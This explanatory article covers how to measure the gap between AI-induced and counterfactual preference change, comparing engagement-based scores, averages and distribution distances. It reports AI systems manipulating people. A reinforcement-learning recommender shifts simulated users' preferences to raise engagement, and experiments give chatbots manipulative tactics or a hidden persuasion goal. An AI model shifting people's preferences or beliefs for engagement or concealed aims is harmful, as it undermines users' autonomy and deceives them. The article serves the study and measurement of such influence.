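# Measuring the distance between AI-induced and counterfactual preference change

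## What is being compared when an AI system is said to have shifted someone's preferences?

Recommender systems, chatbots and other AI systems that interact with the same people for weeks or years can change what those people want. To measure how much change a system caused, researchers compare how a person's preferences evolved under the system with how they would have evolved under an alternative, such as a different system or none. This counterfactual cannot be observed, so researchers estimate it from a model or from similar people who received a different treatment at random.

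Preferences also drift for reasons unrelated to AI, so measuring them before and after people use an AI system is not enough to show that the system changed them. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could shift participants' moral judgements in a set direction, and used a control condition to measure how much ratings changed over time anyway. The chatbot shifted judgements in the intended direction, and the effect lasted at least two weeks. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a longer trial, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, on personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. They also reported, for a set of scenarios, whether they would choose an AI and whether they would choose a human. Emotional support from the AI shifted preferences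 even when people had not chosen it. Every group talked to ChatGPT, so comparing the groups measures the effect of one kind of conversation relative to another. Measuring the effect of having an AI to talk to at all would require a different comparison.

### One user and one recommender

The simplest case has a single user and a recommender system, the software that decides which posts, songs or videos a person sees. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models this case as a loop. At time $t$ the user has a *preference state* $u_t$, a vector that records how much the user likes each feature of content. An item $x$ is a vector of the same length, and its value to the user is $u_t^T x$, the sum of the products of matching entries. The recommender shows a list of items, the user picks one, and the user's internal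 state changes, giving a new preference state $u_{t+1}$. The recommender's *policy* $\pi$ is the rule for choosing the next list based on all the lists and choices so far. The sequence $u_0, u_1, u_2, \dots$ is the user's *preference trajectory*.

Every step of this loop can involve chance. The policy may pick its lists partly at random, the user's internal state may respond in more than one way, and people do not always click on what they like best. Carroll and colleagues (2022) model clicks with the conditional logit, a standard *choice model* in which the probability of choosing $x$ among equally common items is proportional to $e^{\beta x^T u_t}$. A larger $\beta$ means more predictable choices. If $\beta = 1$ and a user who values music at 1 and politics at 0 is offered one item of each kind, the user picks music with probability $e/(e+1)$, or about 73%, and politics with probability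 of about 27%.

For illustration, we add a crude rule of change: after each click, the user likes only the kind of item just clicked. Over two rounds there are four possible trajectories, and their probabilities depend on the policy. The table compares a policy that always offers one item of each kind with one that offers only politics once the user has clicked on politics.

| Preference trajectory | Always one of each | Only politics after a political click |
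|---|---|---|
| music → music → music | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| music → music → politics | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| music → politics → politics | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| music → politics → music | 0.07 | 0 |

Each column is a *path law*, the probability distribution over whole preference trajectories that a policy produces. No single row describes what a recommender does to this user. The process is also path-dependent. Under the second policy, one stray click in the first round rules out a return to music, while a user who clicked on music still has both options.

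*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a real platform. The experiment randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved an overall index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Among the 3,759 who had been using the algorithm, switching to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, even though this group was three times as large, which would have made a small effect easier to detect. The paper's explanation is that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activist accounts, which they keep following after they turn it off. The results of a chronological feed therefore depend on what came before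 it, so a claim about what would have happened without the algorithm has to specify when the period without it begins.

### Influence as a difference between path laws

The most general definition of influence in this literature compares path laws directly. It comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, who extend the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities for moving between states, and one fixed reward function that scores what happens. In the extended version, the *dynamic reward* Markov decision process, the reward function belongs to the person and can change. A parameter $\theta_t$ stands for the person's "cognitive state" at time $t$, which includes anything that affects their evaluations: preferences,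 but also beliefs and emotions. The transition function

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

gives the probability of the next outside state $s$ and the next cognitive state $\theta$, given the present ones and the AI system's action $a_t$. Once someone fixes a policy, these probabilities determine how likely every sequence $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ is over a horizon of $H$ steps.

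Carroll and colleagues (2024) then assume an inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system does nothing at every step, and call the path law under it the "natural reward evolution". A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

The running example is Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. If left alone, Bob stays in his natural state with certainty. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who then wants more conspiracy theories. By this definition, a system influences Bob whether it exposes him every day or with probability one in a million, because even in the second case the two path laws differ slightly.

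The definition is therefore a yes-or-no test, and almost every system in use will count as influencing preferences. The exception is a setting that Carroll and colleagues (2024) call "uninfluenceable", where every policy, however manipulative, produces the natural evolution. It is hard to think of a product with daily users that fits. The 2022 paper states that any recommender policy will have some influence on preferences, and Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, call preventing all such influence "an implausible goal". Training objectives that require equal path laws mostly leave the system with nothing to do. Moreover, two path laws estimated from finite data will practically never match exactly, even if the true ones do.

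Saying that an AI system shifted someone's preferences also doesn't mean that anything bad happened. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a second case, in which an AI personal trainer nudges Diana, who is tired, to exercise, after which she feels energised and wants the nudges. This case has the same mathematical structure as that of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Most people will judge the two cases differently, but they must base that judgement on something other than the path laws. For a designer or a regulator, the useful question about either system is how far the preferences moved relative to the baseline, and answering it requires a distance.

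### Compared with what

Any such distance is relative to a *baseline*, usually a baseline policy that generates the counterfactual trajectory. Researchers use or propose several:

- **Initial preferences:** the person as they were at the start, held fixed.
- **A random recommender:** items chosen by chance, which Carroll and colleagues (2022) use to approximate "natural preference shifts".
- **Inaction:** the AI system is present but does nothing at any step.
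- **A human tutor:** Kanwal and Tran's suggestion for education, where some change is the purpose.
- **A chronological feed:** the newest posts first, as in the experiment on X.
- **Another recommender, or no platform at all:** both appear in studies of how algorithms amplify content.

All of these baselines except fixed initial preferences can change over time. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) study a model of biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they already lean towards and away from content they dislike. They cite an earlier proof by Hązła and colleagues that under this model a population polarises almost surely in the long run, even if everyone sees the same randomly chosen items. So if the baseline is a random recommender, a population could split into two opposing camps and show no induced shift, provided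 the random recommender would have split it in the same way.

### Two people, two weeks

The remaining terms come from probability theory, and an example with two people is enough to explain them. Ana and Ben each have a score from 0 to 10 for their appetite for political content. In the first week, Ana is at 2 and Ben is at 8. Under the baseline policy, both scores stay the same. Under the AI system, the scores swap by the second week, leaving Ana at 8 and Ben at 2.

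Under either policy, a person picked at random from the two in the second week has a score of 2 half the time and 8 half the time. This distribution at one point in time, which ignores how people got there, is the *marginal*, and here the marginals agree in both weeks. The path laws differ because the baseline produces the trajectories 2 → 2 and 8 → 8, while the AI system produces 2 → 8 and 8 → 2.

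Measuring the gap in the second week requires a *ground distance* between two single preference states, such as the difference in points, and a *coupling*, which is a way of pairing the outcomes under one policy with those under the other. Pairing each person with their own counterfactual self gives an average distance of 6 points. Pairing Ana under the AI system with Ben under the baseline (both at 8), and Ben under the AI system with Ana under the baseline (both at 2), gives an average of zero. Both couplings respect the marginals, but the first average measures the change in each person's preferences, while the second measures the change in the overall mix of views.

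If the AI system instead moves Ana to 8 and leaves Ben at 8, every coupling of the second-week scores gives an average of 3 points, whichever policy one starts from. The smallest average over all couplings is a *metric*, which means that it is never negative, is zero only when the two distributions are identical, is symmetric, and obeys the triangle inequality, so going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B.

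A *divergence* is also zero only for equal distributions, but it need not be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality. The best-known one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities, weighted by one of the distributions. Averaged under the AI system, where the score is always 8, it is $\log(1/0.5)$, about 0.69. Averaged under the baseline, it is infinite, because a score of 2 has probability 0.5 under the baseline and 0 under the AI system.

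### Four choices behind every number

Anyone who reports how far an AI system shifted preferences has made four choices, stated or not. One is how to measure the difference. Ana's move from 2 to 8 came out above as 3, 0.69 or infinity, depending on the measure. Published formulas add other measures, including the distance between average preferences, which would miss the swap because Ana and Ben average 5 either way.

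They have also chosen between comparing preferences at a single time and comparing whole histories. In the swap, the second-week marginals are the same under both policies, but the path laws have no trajectory in common.

Comparing whole histories still leaves open whether to compare individuals or populations. Suppose Ana and Ben had both started at 5, and that Ana would move to 2 and Ben to 8 under the baseline, but Ana to 8 and Ben to 2 under the AI system. For a randomly chosen member of the pair, the probability distribution over paths is the same in both cases, with 5 → 2 and 5 → 8 equally likely, even though each person ends up 6 points from where they would otherwise have been.

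The last choice is which dimensions of preference to measure, and on what scale. Kanwal and Tran distinguish layers that run from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and an AI system may change one layer without changing another. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants it, which a learning algorithm could easily record as a change of preference. On X, the algorithm shifted opinions about policy priorities, the investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, but had no significant effect on partisanship or on hostility between parties, so a study that measured only partisanship would have reported no shift. The reported size of an effect also depends on the units. Expressing a shift in standard deviations means dividing it by the spread of opinion in the sample, so the same shift in points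 looks larger in a population whose members already agree.

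## How have researchers measured the gap so far?

Two papers give formulas for the distance between induced and baseline preferences. One formula scores the items that people pick, and the other compares average preferences. Most experiments with people instead report a difference between group averages or an odds ratio. Each of these measures can show no difference even when preferences have changed a great deal, though the circumstances in which this happens vary by measure.

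### Scoring the items people pick

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed measuring the gap through engagement, the value $u^T x$ that a user gets from a chosen item. Take the items $x_t^\pi$ that a user picks under a policy $\pi$. Add up their value under the preferences the user has at the time, and subtract their value under the preferences the user would have had under the baseline:

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(u_t^{\pi} - u_t^{\text{safe}})^T x_t^{\pi}\right].$$

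"Safe" preferences are a baseline that the designers trust, here either the user's initial preferences or the "natural" ones under a random recommender. If a recommender has turned a music lover into someone who cares only about politics, each political item the user picks has a value of 1 under the new preferences and 0 under the old ones, so every step adds 1 to the distance.

The formula addresses the paper's concern that a recommender can raise engagement by changing people until they like what it offers. Ordinary engagement figures would count this as a success. Carroll and colleagues wanted a small distance to mean that people would have liked the chosen items even if the recommender had not changed their preferences. They treat a large distance as a reason to examine a system more closely, and accept that this will flag some harmless systems. The formula is also easy to turn into a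 training penalty, because it uses the quantity the recommender already maximises. They write that the formula "could easily be substituted with others".

### A test on simulated users

Nobody can observe the true preferences of real users, so Carroll and colleagues tested the measure on simulated users. Each preference state is a point on a circle divided into 36 bins of 10°. Items lie on the same circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference. The value is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 on the opposite side. Users' preferences start at around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°.

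The circle has two attractors, at 80° and 270°, where users choose more predictably than they do nearby. The choice model's predictability parameter $\beta$ has a local peak of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. More predictable users get more value from the same feed. If the feed contains equal amounts of every kind of item, a user with $\beta = 1$ gets an average value of about 0.45 per pick, and a user with $\beta = 4$ gets about 0.86. A recommender that maximises long-term engagement therefore benefits from moving people to 270°, even though they start much closer to 80°.

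The recommender can shift simulated users' preferences because those preferences respond to the feed the users expect. Simulated users expect future feeds to exaggerate the current one, so if one kind of item is twice as common as another now, they expect it to be eight times as common later. They then tend to adopt preferences that the expected feed would satisfy, but they give nine times as much weight to engagement as judged by their current preferences.

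Carroll and colleagues trained two recommenders. One is "myopic" and maximises engagement at the next step only. The other uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. They also trained a version of each with a penalty for moving users away from the two baselines. The table gives totals over ten steps, averaged over 1,000 simulated trajectories. The three value columns come from the paper, and the distances are calculated from them by subtraction.

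| Recommender | Value under induced preferences | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Distance from initial | Distance from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

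These figures assume exact knowledge of how the simulated users change; the paper also reports results with a learned model of the users. No total value can exceed 10, so 7.49 is high. The unpenalised reinforcement learner achieved it with items that its users would, on average, have slightly disliked after the same time with a random recommender. Plots of the simulated preferences show that this is because users drift towards one attractor under the random recommender, while reinforcement learning drives them to the other, almost on the opposite side of the circle.

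In this simulation, the measure ranks the systems in the order that the plots suggest. How much worse one system looks than another depends on how one combines the columns. Carroll and colleagues add the three value columns together, and by that total the unpenalised reinforcement learner is 35% worse than the myopic recommender. By distance from natural preferences, it is 2.3 times as far away. The total makes the difference look smaller because the reinforcement learner's extra engagement improves its total but also increases its distance.

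### Why the engagement measure is not a metric

The penalised reinforcement learner's distance from initial preferences is −0.93. A metric cannot be negative, and even users whose preferences had not changed at all would be at a distance of 0. Sampling error does not explain the result. The distance is the difference between two values whose standard errors are both below 0.1, so its standard error is below 0.2.

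A negative step occurs when the chosen item suits the baseline preferences better than the current ones. Suppose a user has drifted from 130° to 100°, but the feed is still full of items at 130° and the user picks one. Its value is $\cos 30°$, or 0.87, under the current preferences and 1 under the initial ones, so the step contributes −0.13. Negative steps can offset positive ones, so a user could differ from the baseline at every step and still have a total of zero.

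The measure isn't symmetric either. If a user would pick the same item under both policies, swapping the two trajectories reverses the sign of that step.

Taking the absolute value at each step would remove the negative numbers but not the more serious problem that the formula measures only the part of the change that lies in the direction of the chosen item. On the circle, preferences at 70° and 130° give the same value to an item at 100°, so a user who moves from 70° to 130° and picks that item adds nothing to the distance. In a model with separate scores for music and politics, a user who picks only music can come to love or hate politics without affecting the result. Acquired dislikes are especially easy to miss. If an app turns its users against classical music, they will stop choosing it, and the formula will include few classical items that could reveal the change.

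The distance also depends on how predictable the user's choices are. With a feed that contains every kind of item equally, a 90° gap between induced and baseline preferences adds about 0.45 per step if the user chooses with $\beta = 1$, and 0.86 if the choices are more predictable, with $\beta = 4$. A system that makes people more predictable will therefore tend to get a larger distance for the same change in preferences, which may be useful for detecting manipulation but is a drawback for measuring preferences.

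There is a further problem when the baseline is itself random. Let the system under test be the random recommender, and compare it with itself by drawing the induced and baseline preferences independently. Both have the same distribution, so the distance should be zero. In fact it is

$$\sum_t \left(\mathbb{E}[x_t^T u_t] - \mathbb{E}[x_t]^T\,\mathbb{E}[u_t]\right),$$

the summed covariance between what people choose and what they prefer. This is positive whenever preferences vary between users and people tend to choose what they like.

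Suppose half the users like only music, half like only politics, and nobody's preferences ever change. The feed always offers one item of each kind. With $\beta = 1$, users pick their favourite 73% of the time, so the average value of a pick is 0.73 under the user's own preferences and 0.5 under those of a randomly drawn user. This difference of 0.23 recurs at every step, so the distance after ten steps is 2.3, even though the system has had no effect on anyone.

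Carroll and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating each simulated user's initial preferences and predicting the baseline preferences from there, so that music lovers are mostly compared with music lovers. But two users who start with the same preferences can still diverge by chance, so some covariance remains. Determining how much of the penalised system's distance of 0.71 is due to this covariance would require computing the random recommender's distance from itself in the same way.

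### The distance between average preferences

Kanwal and Tran avoid several of these problems by leaving the chosen items out. In their notation, $\theta_t$ is the person's preference state at time $t$ and $\pi_0$ is the baseline policy. They average the preference state under each policy, measure the distance $d$ between the two averages, and add up the results over time:

$$J_{\text{inf}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right).$$

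The choice of $d$ depends on how one represents preferences. For vectors, Kanwal and Tran suggest the straight-line distance or the sum of absolute differences. For probability distributions over actions or rankings, they suggest the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance over all couplings, as in the example of Ana and Ben. If nobody can observe the preference states, they propose comparing the choices those states would lead to in a fixed situation. The paper presents the formula as part of a limit on AI systems' influence and includes no experiment.

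With any of these choices, the result is never negative, and a system compared with itself scores zero. A shift in attitudes to politics counts even if the user picks only music. The sum also depends on how long a shift lasts. A shift of one unit that appears at the first of ten steps and lasts adds 10 to the total, but it adds only 1 if it appears at the last step.

The measure averages preferences across people before computing the distance, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose everyone in a population would stay at 0 on a political scale under the baseline policy. Under the AI system, half of them move left by 0.1 per step and the other half move right by 0.1 per step. After ten steps, half are at −1 and half are at +1. Everyone is a full unit from where they would have been, but the average is 0 at every step under both policies, so the total distance is zero.

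A more sophisticated $d$ does not help. Suppose a preference state is a probability distribution over two actions, such as reading a left-wing or a right-wing article. Under the baseline, everyone reads each kind half the time. Under the AI system, half the people read only left-wing articles and the rest read only right-wing ones. The average distribution is 50–50 in both cases, so the Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein distances between the averages are zero.

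Computing the averages separately for each person would reveal the two camps, as long as the system pushes each person in a predictable direction. But someone equally likely to end up in either camp would still score zero.

The engagement measure does detect this kind of split. Suppose left-wing and right-wing articles are at −1 and +1 on the scale, and people in each camp pick articles that match their new views. Each pick at the end then has a value of 1 under the induced preferences and 0 under the baseline preferences. Neither formula is simply better than the other, because averages miss changes that cancel out across people, and engagement misses changes that do not affect the value of the chosen items.

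### What experiments report

The same cancellation affects most measurements on real people. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, give a general formula for such comparisons. It covers any lasting change in a person, including skills, biases and reliance on AI. If $X_0$ is a person's starting state, $\Gamma$ one history of interaction and $\Gamma^c$ a comparison history, the average effect is

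$$\mathbb{E}_{X_0}\left[\Phi(X_0, \Gamma) - \Phi(X_0, \Gamma^c)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ gives the state that the person ends up in. An experiment can estimate this without seeing anyone's counterfactual self, because the average of the individual differences equals the difference between the group averages. For the same reason, people who move in opposite directions cancel out.

One refinement from Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues is to measure the gap at several times after the interaction ends. If a gap of 10 points shrinks to 4, the people who used the AI system may have moved back, or the comparison group may have caught up, so researchers need to look at both groups. Their reanalysis of an experiment in which AI dialogues corrected misconceptions about psychology shows that movement in the comparison group can account for part of the shrinkage.

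The other refinement is to report a plus, minus or zero for each dimension of the person's state instead of a single total. A zero requires statistical evidence that the difference lies within a margin too small to matter; a non-significant result is not enough. The example given is an experiment by Vicente and colleagues with 86 medical students, some of whom trained with an AI system that was mostly right but made one systematic error. When those students later worked without it, they were slightly more accurate on some cases but repeated its error on others. Reporting separate signs for accuracy and bias shows both results but not their size.

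It is also hard to tell from averages how much people vary. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI agent that was trying to change it. Those who saw warnings about the agent's manipulative tactics during the conversation moved towards its goal by 3.30 points on average, compared with 15.30 points for those who saw no warnings. This 12-point gap is substantial, but the standard deviations of the individual shifts were larger, at 22.59 points with warnings and 25.00 without. If the shifts were roughly normally distributed, more than a quarter of the participants without warnings moved away from the agent's goal. Some of this spread is probably noise in how people use the scale, which can't be distinguished from real differences in how people responded using the group averages alone.

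With repeated measurements, researchers can also compare rates of change. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tracked people's preferences over 20 daily sessions with AI systems that the researchers had adjusted to seek or avoid a relationship with the user. The paper reports the gap between the two groups' average preferences, as estimated by a regression, and whether their preferences changed at different rates. These are separate measures because two groups can differ by a constant amount from the first session onwards, or start out equal and drift apart.

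Another approach is to count people whose preferences cross a threshold. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the health part of the study, participants rated their preference between two fictitious food supplements from 0 to 100, then rated it again after either talking to the model or reading a set of information cards. Participants who started on the opposite side of 50 from the promoted option counted as a "flip" if they crossed over. The others counted as a "strengthening" if they moved further in the promoted direction.

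The result is an odds ratio relative to the cards. If 40% of people flip after talking to the model and 20% after reading the cards, the odds are 0.67 and 0.25, and the ratio is about 2.7. A ratio of 1 means that the model and the cards were equally effective. The model may still have influenced people in that case, because the cards also favoured one option.

These odds ratios don't measure how far people moved. Someone who goes from 49 to 51 counts as having flipped, while someone who goes from 10 to 49 does not. But measuring flipped and strengthened preferences separately did reveal differences that an average could hide. When Akbulut and colleagues instructed the model to use manipulative tactics, more people flipped their choice of supplement than with the cards. When they gave the model a hidden goal without telling it to manipulate, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen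 an existing preference. They acknowledge that odds ratios are not well suited to detecting broader shifts in a distribution, and add tests of whether the outcomes are equally frequent across conditions and countries. Those tests use the same yes-or-no outcomes, so they don't measure the size of the movement either.

Comparing the full distributions avoids both averaging and drawing an arbitrary line. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) does this for a simulated social network where recommendations and neighbours influence people's opinions. In the baseline, nobody clicks on recommendations, so only neighbours affect each other. When users always respond to recommendations in the same way, their final opinions move substantially towards the recommended content. When they click less as their opinions drift, the final distribution stays close to the baseline. Plots of these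 distributions would show whether there are two opposing camps, but measuring how close a distribution is to the baseline requires a distance between distributions.

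## Which measure of difference suits preferences at a single moment?

Suppose researchers place everyone in a population on a five-point political scale, from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right). They want to compare people's positions under a baseline policy with their positions at the same moment under two AI systems. Policy A moves everyone one step to the right, except those already at +2, and Policy B polarises the population.

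| Position | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Policy A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Policy B | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

The average position is 0 under the baseline, 0.9 under policy A and 0 under policy B. Policy B triples the share of people at the extremes, from 20% to 60%, but the average again doesn't reflect this polarisation. Measures that use the full distributions show a difference from the baseline under both policies, but which policy appears to have changed preferences more depends on the measure.

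### Comparing the share at each position

Let $p_i$ be the share of people at position $i$ under the baseline, and $q_i$ the share under the AI system. Total variation adds up the differences and halves the sum:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |q_i - p_i|.$$

Total variation is 0.4 for both policies. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, give two interpretations of this number. It is the largest difference between the policy and the baseline in the probability of any event. Under policy A, 70% of people are right of centre, compared with 30% under the baseline, and under policy B, 60% are at the extremes, compared with 20%. It is also the smallest share of people who must have moved. Policy A moves 90% of people, but the same distribution could result from moving only 40% of people, each by a greater distance.

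The Kullback–Leibler divergence uses ratios instead of differences. Measured from the baseline, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

With natural logarithms, this is 0.40 for policy A and 0.43 for policy B. A value of 0.40 means that the positions people hold under policy A are, on geometric average, $e^{0.40}$ or about 1.5 times as likely under that policy as under the baseline. Policy B scores higher because it triples the share at both extremes, and each tripling adds 0.33. Policy A triples the share at only one extreme and doubles the share at +1, and the doubling adds 0.28.

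Reversing the order gives $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which is 0.45 for policy B and infinite for policy A, because policy A leaves nobody at −2. The divergence from the baseline is infinite when an AI system creates a view that nobody would otherwise have held, and the reversed version is infinite when the system eliminates a view.

Replacing the zero with a small share removes the infinity, but the result depends on the share chosen. If 1% of people remain at −2, the reversed divergence for policy A is 0.41, lower than policy B's. If 0.1% remain, it is 0.63, and if 0.001% remain, it is 1.09.

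The chi-squared distance gives even more weight to rare views:

$$\chi^2(Q,P) = \sum_i \frac{(q_i - p_i)^2}{p_i}.$$

The chi-squared distance is 0.85 for policy A and 1.05 for policy B. Because it divides by the baseline share, it gives much more weight to a change when that share is small. If the share of people with an extreme view rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, the distance is 0.1. If support for one of two parties rises from 50% to 51%, it is 0.0004, although total variation is 0.01 in both cases. Chi-squared is not symmetric either, and Gibbs and Su warn that authors disagree about the order of the arguments. With the AI system's shares in the denominator, the distance for policy A would again be infinite.

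The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69. It gives policies A and B almost the same value, 0.103 and 0.104, because a view that is rare under the baseline is less rare in the average of the two distributions being compared. Some papers, such as *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is a metric.

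None of these measures requires a ground distance, so the order of the positions doesn't affect them. *WorldValuesBench* (2024), a test of how well language models predict survey answers in different countries, illustrates the problem. If people always answer 1 on a scale from 1 to 10, a model that always predicts 2 has the same Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human answers as a model that always predicts 10.

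### Counting how far people moved

In symbols, the Wasserstein-1 distance, or smallest average over all couplings, is

$$W_1(P,Q) = \min_{\text{couplings}} \mathbb{E}\left[d(X,Y)\right],$$

where $X$ is a position under the baseline, $Y$ is a position under the AI system, and $d$ is the ground distance between them. On a line with equal steps, one can calculate it without searching for the best coupling. For each position except the last, find the share of people at or to the left of it, and add up the absolute differences between the two distributions. This gives $0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.9$ steps for policy A and $0.2 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.7$ for policy B.

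Policy A now ranks higher because its changes cover more distance. If only the minimum 40% of people moved, they would have to move an average of 2.25 steps under policy A and 1.75 under policy B. Policy A's total equals 90% of people moving one step each.

*On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) offers another way to understand these results. It describes a family of measures, each defined as the largest difference in average score between two distributions, across all the scores it allows. Wasserstein-1 allows any score that changes by at most 1 per step. Position itself is such a score, and its average rises by 0.9 under policy A. Under policy B, the average position does not change, but the average distance from the centre, another allowed score, rises by 0.7, from 0.8 to 1.5.

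The energy distance also uses a ground distance. It compares how far apart two people are when they come from different distributions and when they come from the same one:

$$D_E(P,Q) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,d(X,Y) - \mathbb{E}\,d(X,X') - \mathbb{E}\,d(Y,Y'),$$

where $X'$ and $Y'$ are second, independent draws from the same distributions as $X$ and $Y$. On a line, as Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, note, this is twice the Cramér–von Mises distance, which adds up the squared differences in cumulative shares. The result is 0.50 for policy A and 0.25 for policy B. Squaring widens the gap between them because policy A has one large difference: 70% of people are at or left of the centre under the baseline, but only 30% are under policy A. Under policy B, no cumulative share changes by more than 0.2.

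Maximum mean discrepancy replaces the ground distance with a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that says how similar two preference states are. Its square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y).$$

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-(x-y)^2/2\sigma^2}$, where the width $\sigma$ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. For a width of half a step, the discrepancy is 0.38 for policy A and 0.42 for policy B. For a width of two steps, the ranking reverses, with 0.34 for A and 0.22 for B. A narrow kernel counts neighbouring positions as almost as different as opposite ones, so the result is similar to comparing the share at each position. Widening the kernel gives longer moves more weight.

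Many researchers set the width to the median distance between all pairs of observations. In this example, the width is then one step for either policy, and the results are 0.41 for A and 0.39 for B. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, write that this rule often works well in practice but that little theory explains why.

The kernel also determines whether the measure can detect every kind of change. Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026) explain in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* that maximum mean discrepancy is a metric if the kernel is "characteristic", meaning that no two different distributions give a discrepancy of zero. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but the simple product $k(x,y) = xy$ is not, because it gives a discrepancy equal to the difference between averages, which is 0.9 for policy A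 and 0 for policy B. Sejdinovic and colleagues show that the energy distance is a squared maximum mean discrepancy, up to a constant factor, with a kernel built from the ground distance.

The table brings the results together. The last column shows what happens when the two distributions have no positions in common.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Needs a ground distance? | Without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
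| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.40 | No | 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler, from baseline | 0.40 | 0.43 | No | Infinite |
| Kullback–Leibler, reversed | Infinite | 0.45 | No | Infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.103 | 0.104 | No | 0.69 |
| Chi-squared, from baseline | 0.85 | 1.05 | No | Infinite |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Yes | Grows with the gap |
| Energy distance | 0.50 | 0.25 | Yes | Grows with the gap |
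| Maximum mean discrepancy, Gaussian, width 1 | 0.41 | 0.39 | Needs a kernel | Grows, then levels off |

### When the distributions do not overlap

Even large populations can easily fail to overlap when preference states are vectors. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017), a paper about training image generators, gives an example that carries over to preferences. Suppose people differ in how much they like music but have no interest in politics, and an AI system then raises everyone's interest in politics from 0 to $\theta$. On a chart with politics on one axis and music on the other, the populations with and without this change lie on parallel lines, so they don't overlap.

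For any $\theta$ above zero, total variation is 1, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite in both directions, so these measures give a barely noticeable nudge the same score as a complete transformation. Wasserstein-1 is $\theta$. Arjovsky and colleagues were concerned that a system can't learn how to improve from a measure stuck at its maximum. This would also matter if the measure were used as a training penalty.

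Jensen–Shannon divergence can level off even when two distributions still overlap slightly. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) shows that as two identical bell curves move apart, the divergence soon stops rising noticeably, while Wasserstein-1 keeps growing in proportion to the gap. Maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel also levels off. If everyone in a population moves from one shared position to another, a kernel of width 1 gives 0.89 for one step and 1.32 for two, but never more than 1.41.

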